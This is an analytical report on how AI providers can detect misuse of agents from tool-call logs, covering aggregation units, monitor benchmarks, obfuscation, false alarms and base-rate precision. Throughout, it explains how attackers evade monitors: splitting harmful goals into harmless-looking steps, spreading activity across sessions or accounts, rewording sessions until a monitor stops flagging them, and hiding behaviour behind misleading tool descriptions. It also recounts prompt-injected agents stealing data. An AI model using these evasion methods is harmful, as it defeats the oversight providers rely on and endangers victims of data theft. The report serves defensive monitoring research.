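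Fast attacks also leave less time to build up an account's history. In one case from Google's third-quarter findings, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. An analyst who reviewed accounts once a week would have found the complete set of techniques well after thousands of passwords had been stolen. The account may also be the wrong thing to follow. Anthropic banned several accounts in the GTG-1002 case as it identified them, so any one of them may have held only part of the attack.

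## How the amount of activity added together changes what is detected

An attack may be spread over several accounts, and even within one account it can be longer or shorter than the stretch of activity a detector judges. Aggregation means combining calls into one unit of judgement, and there are five common units:

| Unit | What it can reveal | What it can hide | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | An act that is harmful by itself, such as emailing a password file to a stranger | A plan made of harmless-looking steps | The call, preferably with its contents |
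| Window of consecutive calls | A short burst of sensitive calls | Steps that are far apart | The order of the calls |
| Session | A whole task, including how one step led to the next | A short burst in a long session, or a task split across sessions | A reliable way to tell which calls belong together |
| Account | A goal pursued over weeks | One bad session among many good ones, or an attack that uses several accounts | Each customer's stored history |
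| Population | Accounts that act together | Anything that only one customer does | Comparable records of everyone's activity |

### Single calls

Anthropic's study of almost a million API tool calls shows what a provider can learn from single calls. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning how much harm the action could cause, and from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how far the agent was acting without explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores. A cluster of calls that built backdoors, disguised as ordinary software features, to steal API keys averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy.

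Most calls were low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so this group would probably include the last step of many data thefts, along with a lot of ordinary correspondence.

Measuring an action as a percentage of calls can make it seem rare even if it happens in most sessions. If every session had 125 calls and ended with one email to a customer, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every session would include an irreversible call. Anthropic couldn't group API calls into sessions, so it couldn't determine from its data how many sessions included an irreversible action.

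Anthropic also sampled individual calls, which overrepresents long workflows. A session with 500 calls had 100 times as many chances to appear in the sample as a session with five. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls but may account for a smaller share of the jobs people give to agents. Misuse that takes only a few calls would be hard to find in such a sample.

The clusters can hide misuse too. If a cluster has 99 calls with a risk score of 1 and one call with a score of 10, its average is 1.09. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few distinct calls or too few customers, which would leave out a new kind of attack by a single customer, however dangerous. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people generally use agents, but the same method would miss many of the rarest cases if it were used to look for misuse.

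Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, though Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate this. Human involvement is some reassurance about overreach but not about misuse, where a person is directing the harm.

Anthropic scored calls one at a time, but Claude could read the system prompt and the conversation before each call. One way to join calls into sessions would be to match requests that start with the same text, because an agent often sends the conversation so far with each new request. But this would fail when an agent shortens its history to save space, or passes part of a job to another agent with a new prompt. Early in a session, it could also confuse two users whose agents have the same opening instructions. Grouping calls by time can fail when one customer runs several jobs at once, or when an attacker waits before continuing.

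### Windows and sessions

Suppose an agent makes 500 calls in a session, and 10 of them are sensitive, such as reading customer records or uploading files. The sensitive calls are 2% of the session, which may be normal for that kind of work. But if all 10 fall within one window of 20 calls, they make up half of that window, and a detector that examines windows is much more likely to flag them.

The disadvantage is that a session now gets many tests instead of one. Dividing 500 calls into separate windows of 20 gives 25 windows. If the false positive rate is 0.1% for each window, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a legitimate session is

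1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵ ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. To get this back down to 0.1% per session, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.004% per window. That requires a stricter threshold, which would miss more misuse. In practice, the windows of a session aren't independent. An agent that is legitimately testing a company's security may make sensitive calls in one window after another, so the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer sessions.

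Separate windows can also split a burst. If the sensitive calls are numbers 16 to 25, five fall in the first window and five in the next, making up only a quarter of each. Starting a new window every 10 calls solves this, because any run of 10 calls then fits inside at least one window. However, this increases the number of windows to 49, and the false positive rate for the session could be as high as 4.9%. Snowflake's own detector splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, then combines the findings into one result for each session.

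No window size suits every attack. If the 10 sensitive calls came 50 calls apart, no window of 20 would contain more than one. The detector could instead count the sensitive calls in the whole session, rather than calculate their share, and would still find all 10. But counts grow with session length. If 1% of an honest agent's calls are sensitive, it will average five sensitive calls in a session of 500 and 10 in a session of 1,000.

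### Reading a split task from the beginning

Counting treats each sensitive call as a separate piece of evidence. A language model can instead reread the conversation at every step and judge what the steps would accomplish together. This should help against decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this with 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset. Each harmful task consisted of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Gemma 4, a model from Google, played the agent and also invented the responses from its tools. Monitoring models then scored the conversations for suspicion, one message at a time. These are the results when Gemma 4 was also the monitor:

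| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUROC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The conversation so far | The agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| The conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Quotations picked out of the conversation | The quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

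Recall is measured at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The top two rows give the fairest comparison because both monitors evaluated the agent's current action, but only one had the history. Adding the history cut the share of missed attacks from 21.6% to 5.7%.

Perhaps more surprisingly, a monitor without any history caught over three-quarters of the attacks. The requests were meant to look harmless, but the agent's replies often contained clues to the attack. The replies usually included some of the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls, so a gateway that logs only the calls might catch fewer attacks.

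In the last column, a detection counts only if the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that achieves the user's goal. At message 25 of one conversation, the agent decides to send a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A first flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft.

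Most badly timed flags were early. Of the four monitors, the one that judged intent had the best recall and the worst timing, largely because it flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. This is hardly a problem for a provider that wants to find malicious users, but some early flags had a weaker basis. Many were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of the 21 cases that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet.

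These results are strong evidence for reading a whole session, at least when the attacker isn't trying to evade the monitor. However, one model wrote all the agents' messages, and a 10% false positive rate would be far too high for most real services. Each task also took place in a single conversation, so the study doesn't test whether linking sessions helps a provider.

### Accounts

An attacker can easily evade a per-session threshold by starting new sessions. Suppose a detector flags any session with at least five sensitive calls, and someone uses one account to make one sensitive call in each of 50 sessions. The detector flags none of the sessions, even though the account has made 50 sensitive calls.

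A legitimate security tester might have the same total as someone misusing the tools, so the total alone can't justify a ban. The total also depends on how long the provider has been counting. A customer who makes one sensitive call a week will reach 50 in about a year without doing anything unusual. An account threshold therefore needs a time limit, such as 30 days, and preferably a comparison with customers who do similar work.

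Researchers tracked accounts in this way before AI agents became common. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a defence against attackers who send a machine-learning model many queries to find inputs that fool it. The defence stores each account's queries, searches them for signs of an attack in progress, and cancels the account if it finds any. The paper assumes that opening a new account requires something from the attacker, such as a valid credit card or phone number. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that defences that look for similar queries can also flag harmless ones, such as a series of stills from a security camera.

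A longer history can make an attack harder to notice, even for a language model that reads all of it. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) built 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read them one session at a time, as a full log of all the sessions, and as a buffer of up to 50 entries that a separate program had selected as the most suspicious.

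For a second version of the attacks, Azarafrooz had another model reword the sessions that Claude had flagged when reading them separately. The model kept rewording each session until Claude no longer flagged it or the attempts ran out. Details such as web addresses and file names stayed the same.

| What Claude read | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, cases resembling attacks (of 14) |
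|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

When Claude read the full log, it caught five of the 12 reworded attacks it had missed when reading sessions separately. But it also missed six that it had caught in single sessions. The logs fit well within the model's context window, so Claude had all the evidence. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a large amount of work that looked authorised outweighed a few suspicious sessions, much as 10 sensitive calls can go unnoticed among 500.

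A provider would therefore do better to keep its session-level checks and add account-level ones. Using both caught 19 of the reworded attacks, while the better of the two alone caught 14, but the provider would also get the false alarms from both.

The selected entries gave the best balance of recall and false alarms, but Claude had a different prompt for this test, so some of the improvement may have come from the prompt's wording. Azarafrooz also tested only one family of models, with first-draft prompts. Because the numbers are small, the difference between 23 and 25 attacks could easily be chance, though the drop in recall after rewording is large enough to take seriously.

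### Summaries of summaries

Another way to shorten an account's history is to summarise it in stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer much as a person would. One concern was click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks. A request to click a button on a website could come from a click farm or from someone testing the site, and it may take many such requests to tell which.

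The system works in three steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. This can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, covering what the user seemed to want and what happened in the real world.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
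3. Staff review the reports that seem most concerning. If they agree that there may be a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was current in early 2025, wrote the summaries, and newer models may do better.

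The instructions describe known harms, but the model is also asked to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. It therefore flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions didn't specifically cover. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Sumers and colleagues say the reports on users were highly reliable, but they don't publish precision or recall. The ratings of individual summaries don't establish how reliable the reports are either, because the model has to decide what is important in each interaction before comparing them. In the example of 50 sessions, each summary might reasonably omit the session's single sensitive call as a minor detail. Every summary would then be accurate and nearly complete, but the report on the account would contain no sign of misuse.

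### Groups of accounts

Some campaigns use too many accounts for an analyst to understand them one by one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for a business customer.

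Providers usually try to link such accounts through payment details, devices and network addresses. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether accounts could be linked by their queries alone if an attacker had disguised everything else. The study used chat messages, not tool calls. Khilar added 50 colluding accounts to real weekly logs, each sending as many queries as a typical user, and looked for groups of accounts whose topics changed together compared with earlier weeks.

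Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. The main group detector caught 93% of campaigns that used generated maths questions and 62% of those that used generated programming questions, but only 1% of those that covered a broad range of topics. In a final test on later weeks not used to design the system, it caught 86% to 100% of the simplest campaigns.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When colluders made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined useful recall with an acceptable false positive rate. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%.

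Honest customers also act together. When Khilar simulated people testing a model on a standard set of maths problems from 3 or 10 accounts, the detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks. There is a mathematical limit here as well. Suppose a legitimate group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. The detector must flag that group as often as it flags the campaign, so its false positive rate α is at least π times its recall, and

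recall ≤ α / π

If such a group appears in 20% of weeks and the operator will accept false alarms in 1% of weeks, recall can't exceed 5%. Better modelling can't raise this limit, so the operator would need another kind of evidence to separate the two groups. The limit could be a serious problem for tool-call logs, because many unrelated customers run the same programming agent with the same tools.

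Comparing accounts may be more useful for expanding a known group than for discovering one. When Khilar gave the system 30% of the colluding accounts, it identified 96% to 100% of the whole group. Khilar assumed that the size of the campaign was known and set the thresholds with hindsight, so the figure would probably be lower in practice. Comparing accounts could still help in a case like GTG-1002, where investigators found the accounts gradually.

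### The privacy cost of linking activity

A provider can check a single call and delete it immediately, but to judge an account, it has to store the customer's activity and connect it to what they do later. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, this is necessary because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across sessions and accounts. One of Anthropic's help pages gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

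When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it therefore began keeping prompts and responses for at least 30 days, even for business customers who could previously choose to have nothing stored. Companies such as Microsoft restricted their use of the models. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped the requirement after businesses objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports.

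In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which is designed to find patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. This would expose much less customer data, but it would also make it harder for a reviewer to tell a legitimate tester from an attacker.

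Linked records can reveal private things that no single session does, even when less text is stored. Someone might use a browser agent to find a specialist doctor one week, compare insurance policies the next, and look up sick-leave rules a month later. A summary of the account could make an illness obvious. Anthropic applies the same access controls to its summaries as to the original conversations, which limits who can read them but doesn't make them less revealing.

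Even a month of full records would not cover the slowest attacks. In the earlier example of a network scan in March, a password test in April and a login in May, a provider that deletes all records after 30 days would never have records of all three events at once.

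## How obfuscation weakens functional categories

A provider can keep every record it needs and still misread them, because functional categories rest on assumptions that an attacker can break. Obfuscation means disguising what an activity does or hiding it among other activity. It damages some features of a log and leaves others usable:

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | What still works |
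|---|---|---|
| A tool's name or description states its function | Labels, and the counts and transitions that depend on them | The number, timing and arguments of calls |
| One call does one thing | Counts and transitions | Contents, if the log includes the text of any script |
| Related calls sit together in the log | Transitions | Labels, contents, and counts over the whole session |
| The stated purpose is true | Any content that explains the purpose | Labels, counts, transitions, and content that identifies the target |

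### Four assumptions that can fail

Tool descriptions are often wrong even when nobody is attacking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. About 11% of the tools had no description. Using a checker based on a language model, the researchers found that another 9.9% had descriptions that didn't match their code, and that 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. One tool is described as converting PDFs on the user's own computer, but its code uploads them to an outside service. A labelling model that reads only the description would label the call Transform and miss the Send.

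Many of these mismatches matter little for detecting misuse. In the most common kind, 35% of the total, the tool did less than its description promised. Undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions or sending data out, are more worrying. They made up about a quarter of the mismatches, or 2.5% of all the tools.

An operator could label tools from their code instead. Shi and colleagues' checker collects a tool's main function, the other functions it calls, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It asks a language model whether the tool's description and code agree, then whether they conflict, and uses a third prompt to resolve any inconsistency between the two answers. On 400 tools that people also checked, the checker found 47% of the mismatches with the first question alone and 97% with the full procedure.

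The 97% is probably too high for tools in general, because the checker had already flagged half of the 400 tools. Reviewers found five mismatches among the 200 it had passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches in the whole collection, which would put its recall at about 83%.

Labels based on code can also go out of date. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, points out that the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool has not changed since someone approved it. An operator can store a hash of the approved definition and compare it later, but this won't reveal changes to code running on somebody else's server.

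The assumption that one call does one thing already fails for general-purpose tools such as shells, and scripts make the problem worse. *AgentSpy* describes a run in which an agent checked a bibliography for fabricated references. The agent looked up seven titles by running a few lines of code. The tool-call log records this as one action, but the code made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications. Counts and transitions taken from the log would leave out all of these connections, as they would the steps of session B if it ran as one shell command.

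Related calls can end up far apart because an agent is doing two jobs at once, or because someone has split the work across sessions. Suppose the four calls of the theft in session B (R, T, W, S) alternate with four harmless Reads:

R, R, T, R, W, R, S, R

The theft's transitions from Transform to Write and from Write to Send have disappeared. The counts still include one Write and one Send, but the Send is now one call in eight instead of one in four. The compressed file's name also still appears in the contents of both the call that saved it and the call that sent it.

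If a user lies about their purpose, all the functional labels are still correct. The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, claimed to be doing defensive testing, but a server scan is labeled as a scan whoever requests it. The false explanation would mislead someone reading the contents, who would use it to interpret the scan. The server's address is better evidence, because a genuine tester should be able to prove that the server's owner agreed to the test.

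An accurate label doesn't help detect an agent's misuse if the agent never made the call. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents taking an airline customer-service test. To compute a score, the grading program replayed the correct actions, and the software saved them as if the agent had taken them. The grader's actions were in 68% of the records, including 58 in which the agent had made no tool calls. This was a mistake, not obfuscation, but a detector trained on these records would learn patterns in the grader's calls as well as the agents'.

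### Labelling activity by its effects

An operator can avoid relying on tool names by labelling operating-system activity. AgentSpy records this activity by running the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and logging the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts.

It then summarises each run as a star graph. The central point stands for the whole run, and each point around it stands for a command the agent ran, a file it read or wrote, or a host (another machine) it contacted. The line to each point gives the type of action and how many times it happened. In the bibliography example, Crossref would be one point, and its line would include the 35 connections.

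Most of these lines fit easily into functional categories. Running a program is Execute, and opening a file is Read or Write. Connections are harder to classify, because an agent can contact a host to fetch a page or to upload a customer table. To tell the two apart, an operator would also need to know how much data went in each direction, and even that would not be conclusive.

To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts the counts into proportions, separately for commands, files and hosts. For each type, the similarity is

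Σ min(pᵣ, qᵣ) / Σ max(pᵣ, qᵣ)

where pᵣ and qᵣ are the shares of the two runs' activity that involve resource r, such as a particular host. Suppose one run makes 5/6 of its connections to Crossref and 1/6 to a second database, while another run divides its connections equally. The similarity for hosts is (3/6 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 3/6) = 0.5. The overall similarity is the average for the three types.

The researchers gave the programming agent Codex 77 tasks and ran each task three times with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to one another than were the runs in a set that included a different task.

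That result is much like an AUROC of 0.92, but the test was fairly easy because the different task was always the one whose instructions were least similar. On average, file activity alone separated the tasks about as well as all three types together, at least for the one model the paper describes in detail. File names often occur in only one task, so the graph may mostly reflect which task was run. Zavrak's metadata classifier did well on a random split for a similar reason and then failed on new tasks. A more useful test for misuse would compare harmless and harmful runs of the same task.

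AgentSpy's security test is closer to this. It doesn't use the graph, but applies fixed rules to individual system calls. The rules flag an agent that:

- reads passwords or private keys;
- changes or deletes files outside its workspace;
- runs programs from untrusted locations or gains extra privileges;
- contacts a host that isn't on the task's list of permitted ones.

The test used one attack from each of five categories. In each attack, a package of instructions for the agent directed it to a malicious script. The researchers ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that had the instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18, including every case of data theft, destruction, denial of service and malware.

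The four misses were all backdoors. The script had changed a setting inside the agent's workspace, where the rules allow changes, and the setting would do harm only if the agent later used it. Recording a script's effects can therefore miss misuse that looks like ordinary work when it happens.

AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where no attack took place. With so few runs, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 9%, and it could be higher on work that differs from these five tasks. The attacks were a form of hijacking, but the rules don't depend on what the user asked for, so they should work equally well if a dishonest user tells the agent to read someone's private keys. In that respect they are better suited to detecting misuse than Agent-Sentry, which judges the agent's actions against the user's request.

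### Connecting effects to requests

System records are also limited because they leave out the reason for an action. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a system-level monitor can't tell an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing malware. Their system therefore also captures the messages between the agent and its model. It links an action to a message using three clues: whether the agent started the process, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the model's response, and whether it used a file name, address or command from that response.

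In one trial, an agent was supposed to build a program, but a hidden instruction led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a language model given those 37 flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. This is a single case, and it involved hijacking, not misuse.

Those clues also fail if the effect comes much later. An agent can schedule a program that the operating system starts an hour after the session ends, so the agent's own processes have no part in running it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model and passing it on to whatever the exchange affects. If the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does a process that opens the file later, even in another session.

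Bao and colleagues traced a delayed attack of this kind to the conversation that caused it. In a second case, one session saved a harmful instruction in a file, a later session followed it, and the label connected the two. The recording slowed the agent by 8% at most. But they tested only these two cases and haven't measured how often labels miss a real connection or spread to unrelated activity. A label that spread to most of a computer's files would be of little use to an investigator.

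All three systems have to run on the computer where the agent works, so a model provider can't use them on a customer it suspects of misuse.

### Linking calls by the task they serve

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of related calls that are mixed in with other work. In its main example, a user asks an agent to download software from a website and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the website makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read the user's emails, check an account and clear its own memory. The agent does the user's job at the same time, so harmful and legitimate calls alternate in the log. Two of the harmful calls take no arguments, so methods that follow values from call to call, such as provenance graphs, can't connect them to the rest.

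AgentTracer uses the agent's reasoning to recover the missing links. It is a tool for investigating a known incident, and it starts from a call that someone has already identified as suspicious:

1. It finds the last user request before the suspicious call and takes the part of the log between them.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning and notes what led to each call. If the agent decided to register a key because of something on the website, AgentTracer draws an arrow from the website to the key. The arrows join calls that serve the same task, even if other calls come between them.
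3. It works out what the user's request allows, then checks the action, the target and any conditions for each call.
4. It follows the unauthorised calls back from the suspicious one. If they lead to outside content, such as a web page, AgentTracer reports that content as the source of the attack.

The third step uses functional categories. Yao and colleagues sort operations into 11 classes, with separate ones for reading, updating, deleting and sending a resource. A detector of data theft needs these distinctions, and none of the schemes compared earlier makes all of them. Each class also has notes on what normally accompanies it. If a user asks an agent to summarise a payroll file and send only the summary to an auditor, the agent may find and read the file first, but it may not send the whole file or choose a different recipient.

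Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 successful attacks from each of two datasets. They mixed the logs with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls:

| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks where it found the exact entry point | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of harmful calls recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Share of reported calls that were harmful | 91.1% | 96.0% |

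AgentTracer starts from a known suspicious call and can skip most of the ordinary logs, so the test was easier than those logs make it look. Finding that first call automatically would be much harder.

In a separate test on 100 attacks, Yao and colleagues replaced the links that grouped calls by task with links from each call to the next. The share of harmful calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%, and the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74%. This is good evidence that the order of calls becomes much less informative when an agent mixes tasks.

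On 100 logs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as unauthorised. That rate is low per step, but the errors could affect up to 13 of the 100 logs. The researchers excluded another 25 marked steps from this calculation because the agent had departed from the user's request without any attacker's involvement. An operator using the check to look for attacks would still have to investigate those steps.

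AgentTracer deals only with hijacking. Like Agent-Sentry, it treats the user's request as legitimate, so it would have nothing to trace if the instructions came from a thief. Its second step could still help detect misuse, since an analyst might use it to separate two jobs in one session and judge each on its own. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would also require the agent's reasoning, which isn't always available and may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

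### Remote effects and false purposes

Neither method covers what happens on a remote service. If an agent tells a bank's website to make a payment, a recorder on the agent's computer can log the connection to the bank but not the payment itself, which takes place on the bank's machines. The same applies when an agent deletes records from a cloud database or calls a tool that runs on another company's server. The tool-call log may be the better source in these cases, because the logged arguments can include details such as the payment's amount and recipient. To confirm the payment went through, an investigator would need the bank's records.

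A recorder is likely to miss more of an agent's work when the agent's tools are online services. A programming agent does much of its work on files in its own workspace, which suits AgentSpy. For an agent that manages someone's email and calendar, the recorder might capture little more than repeated connections to the same two hosts.

A false purpose is harder to detect, because even a complete record of effects wouldn't expose it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. Similarly, an intruder on a server and a tester hired by its owner may run the same programs, open the same files and contact the same machine. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and an investigator may have to ask the owner whether they gave it.

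## How the variety of legitimate work produces false alarms

An intruder and a hired tester can leave the same log, and testers aren't the only honest people whose work resembles an attack. An administrator repairing a server, an analyst exporting a database and a researcher running a safety test may all use an agent much as a criminal would:

| Legitimate work | Typical calls | Misuse with similar calls | What would tell them apart |
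|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Scan a network, try passwords, log in to a server | Breaking into the network | The owner agreed to the test |
| Troubleshooting | Read settings and logs, check who has access, stop programs | Sabotage, or looking for a way to gain more access | Someone assigned the repair |
| Bulk data work | Read a whole table, compress it, upload it | Data theft | The company controls the destination |
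| Evaluation of an agent | Any of the above | Any of the above | The target is a simulation |

Tool-call logs rarely contain the facts in the last column. Evaluations can be especially confusing, because their designers often try to make the simulation realistic.

Knowing which agent someone used doesn't help much either. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts in their study had misused Claude Code, which honest programmers also use. People who used only the chat interface, only the API or only programming agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

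### What reviewers found in 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake reported a review of 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal company data. Reviewers compared the original requests with the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes:

| Conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
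| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

The detector's precision on these sessions was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 open cases turn out. Its precision for misuse alone was probably lower, because in some confirmed cases the agent had gone beyond what the user asked for.

The legitimate work included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of performance records, and code for making software faster. Snowflake concluded that neither the mechanics of an action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. If so, raising the detector's threshold wouldn't help much, because it would remove true alarms along with the false ones.

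Snowflake is describing its own product and data, and it says the figures don't represent accuracy in production. The reviewers looked only at sessions the detector had flagged, so the review can't show how much misuse it missed. It also can't give a false positive rate, since Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined to find these 610. The review is still useful evidence about real work, which benchmarks can't provide.

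### A detector that cleared nothing

Training data can make the overlap worse. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify agents' traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. The traces follow OpenTelemetry's format. Zavrak cites this work for its false positive rate of 66.7% and mentions its 35,000 synthetic traces in the same sentence. However, those traces were for training, and the rate comes from a test on only 15 benign ones:

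| | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 benign traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 malicious traces | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The 66.7% figure counts only the ten benign traces that the model labeled malicious. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, the model flagged all 30 traces, so its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. It also used the "malicious" label slightly more often for benign traces than for malicious ones.

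With so few traces, the true rate behind the 66.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The failure to clear any benign traces is less likely to be due to chance, because a model that correctly cleared even a quarter of them would have only about a 1% chance of clearing none of 15.

In one trace, an agent queried a database, created a PDF and emailed the report. The model wrongly classified this as data exfiltration, though it is almost identical to session A, the sales report sent to a manager. The model also misclassified a routine disk space check as an attempt to exhaust resources, and the ordinary steps of testing and releasing software as privilege escalation.

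Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. With few examples of ordinary workflows, the model may have learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. This is plausible, but the 90% estimate doesn't fit the published list of sources very well. About 19,000 of the 80,851 examples, or 24%, came from collections about helpful answers and factual accuracy. These aren't agent traces, though, so the training data could still have included very little normal agent work.

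Del Rosario revised the prompt to say that most business workflows are benign, list signs of benign and malicious activity, and give two worked examples, one of them a report emailed to a manager and labelled benign. The results on the 30 traces were identical. Del Rosario takes this as proof that prompts can't correct a bias from training, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one revised prompt and one model. Retraining on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces would test the explanation better, but Del Rosario only proposes it.

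The same model correctly answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security. Knowledge of attacks doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise normal work, so someone choosing a detector should test it on ordinary traces from their own organisation.

### Precision when misuse is rare

A false positive rate far below 66.7% can still overwhelm reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider examines one million sessions and 1 in 10,000 involves misuse. Suppose its detector has the same recall (0.769) and false positive rate (0.107) as Zavrak's GraphSAGE classifier had on RAS-Eval when given the contents of calls.

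- Of the 100 misuse sessions, it flags 100 × 0.769 ≈ 77.
- Of the 999,900 legitimate sessions, it flags 999,900 × 0.107 ≈ 107,000.

Its precision is 77 / (77 + 107,000), or about 0.07%. A reviewer would have to look at roughly 1,400 alarms to find one case of misuse. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing all of the roughly 107,000 alarms would take almost 9,000 hours.

The general formula is

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)α)

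where b is the base rate (the share of sessions that are misuse), R is recall and α is the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so

α = bR / (1 − b) = 0.0001 × 0.769 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.00008

or about 0.008%. The detector could flag only one legitimate session in every 13,000. There would then be about 154 alarms, and reviewing them would take 13 hours.

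The base rate matters so much that the same detector can look excellent on a benchmark:

| Share of sessions that are misuse | True alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, the share of attacks in RAS-Eval | 661,000 | 15,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,690 | 106,000 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 769 | 107,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77 | 107,000 | 0.07% |

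These figures assume that the detector would detect misuse as well as it detects tampered tool calls, which is doubtful. A better classifier wouldn't improve the figures much. XGBoost, the best one in Zavrak's comparison, would reach about 0.13% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

The argument comes from work on detecting intrusions into computer networks. Axelsson (1999) explains it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

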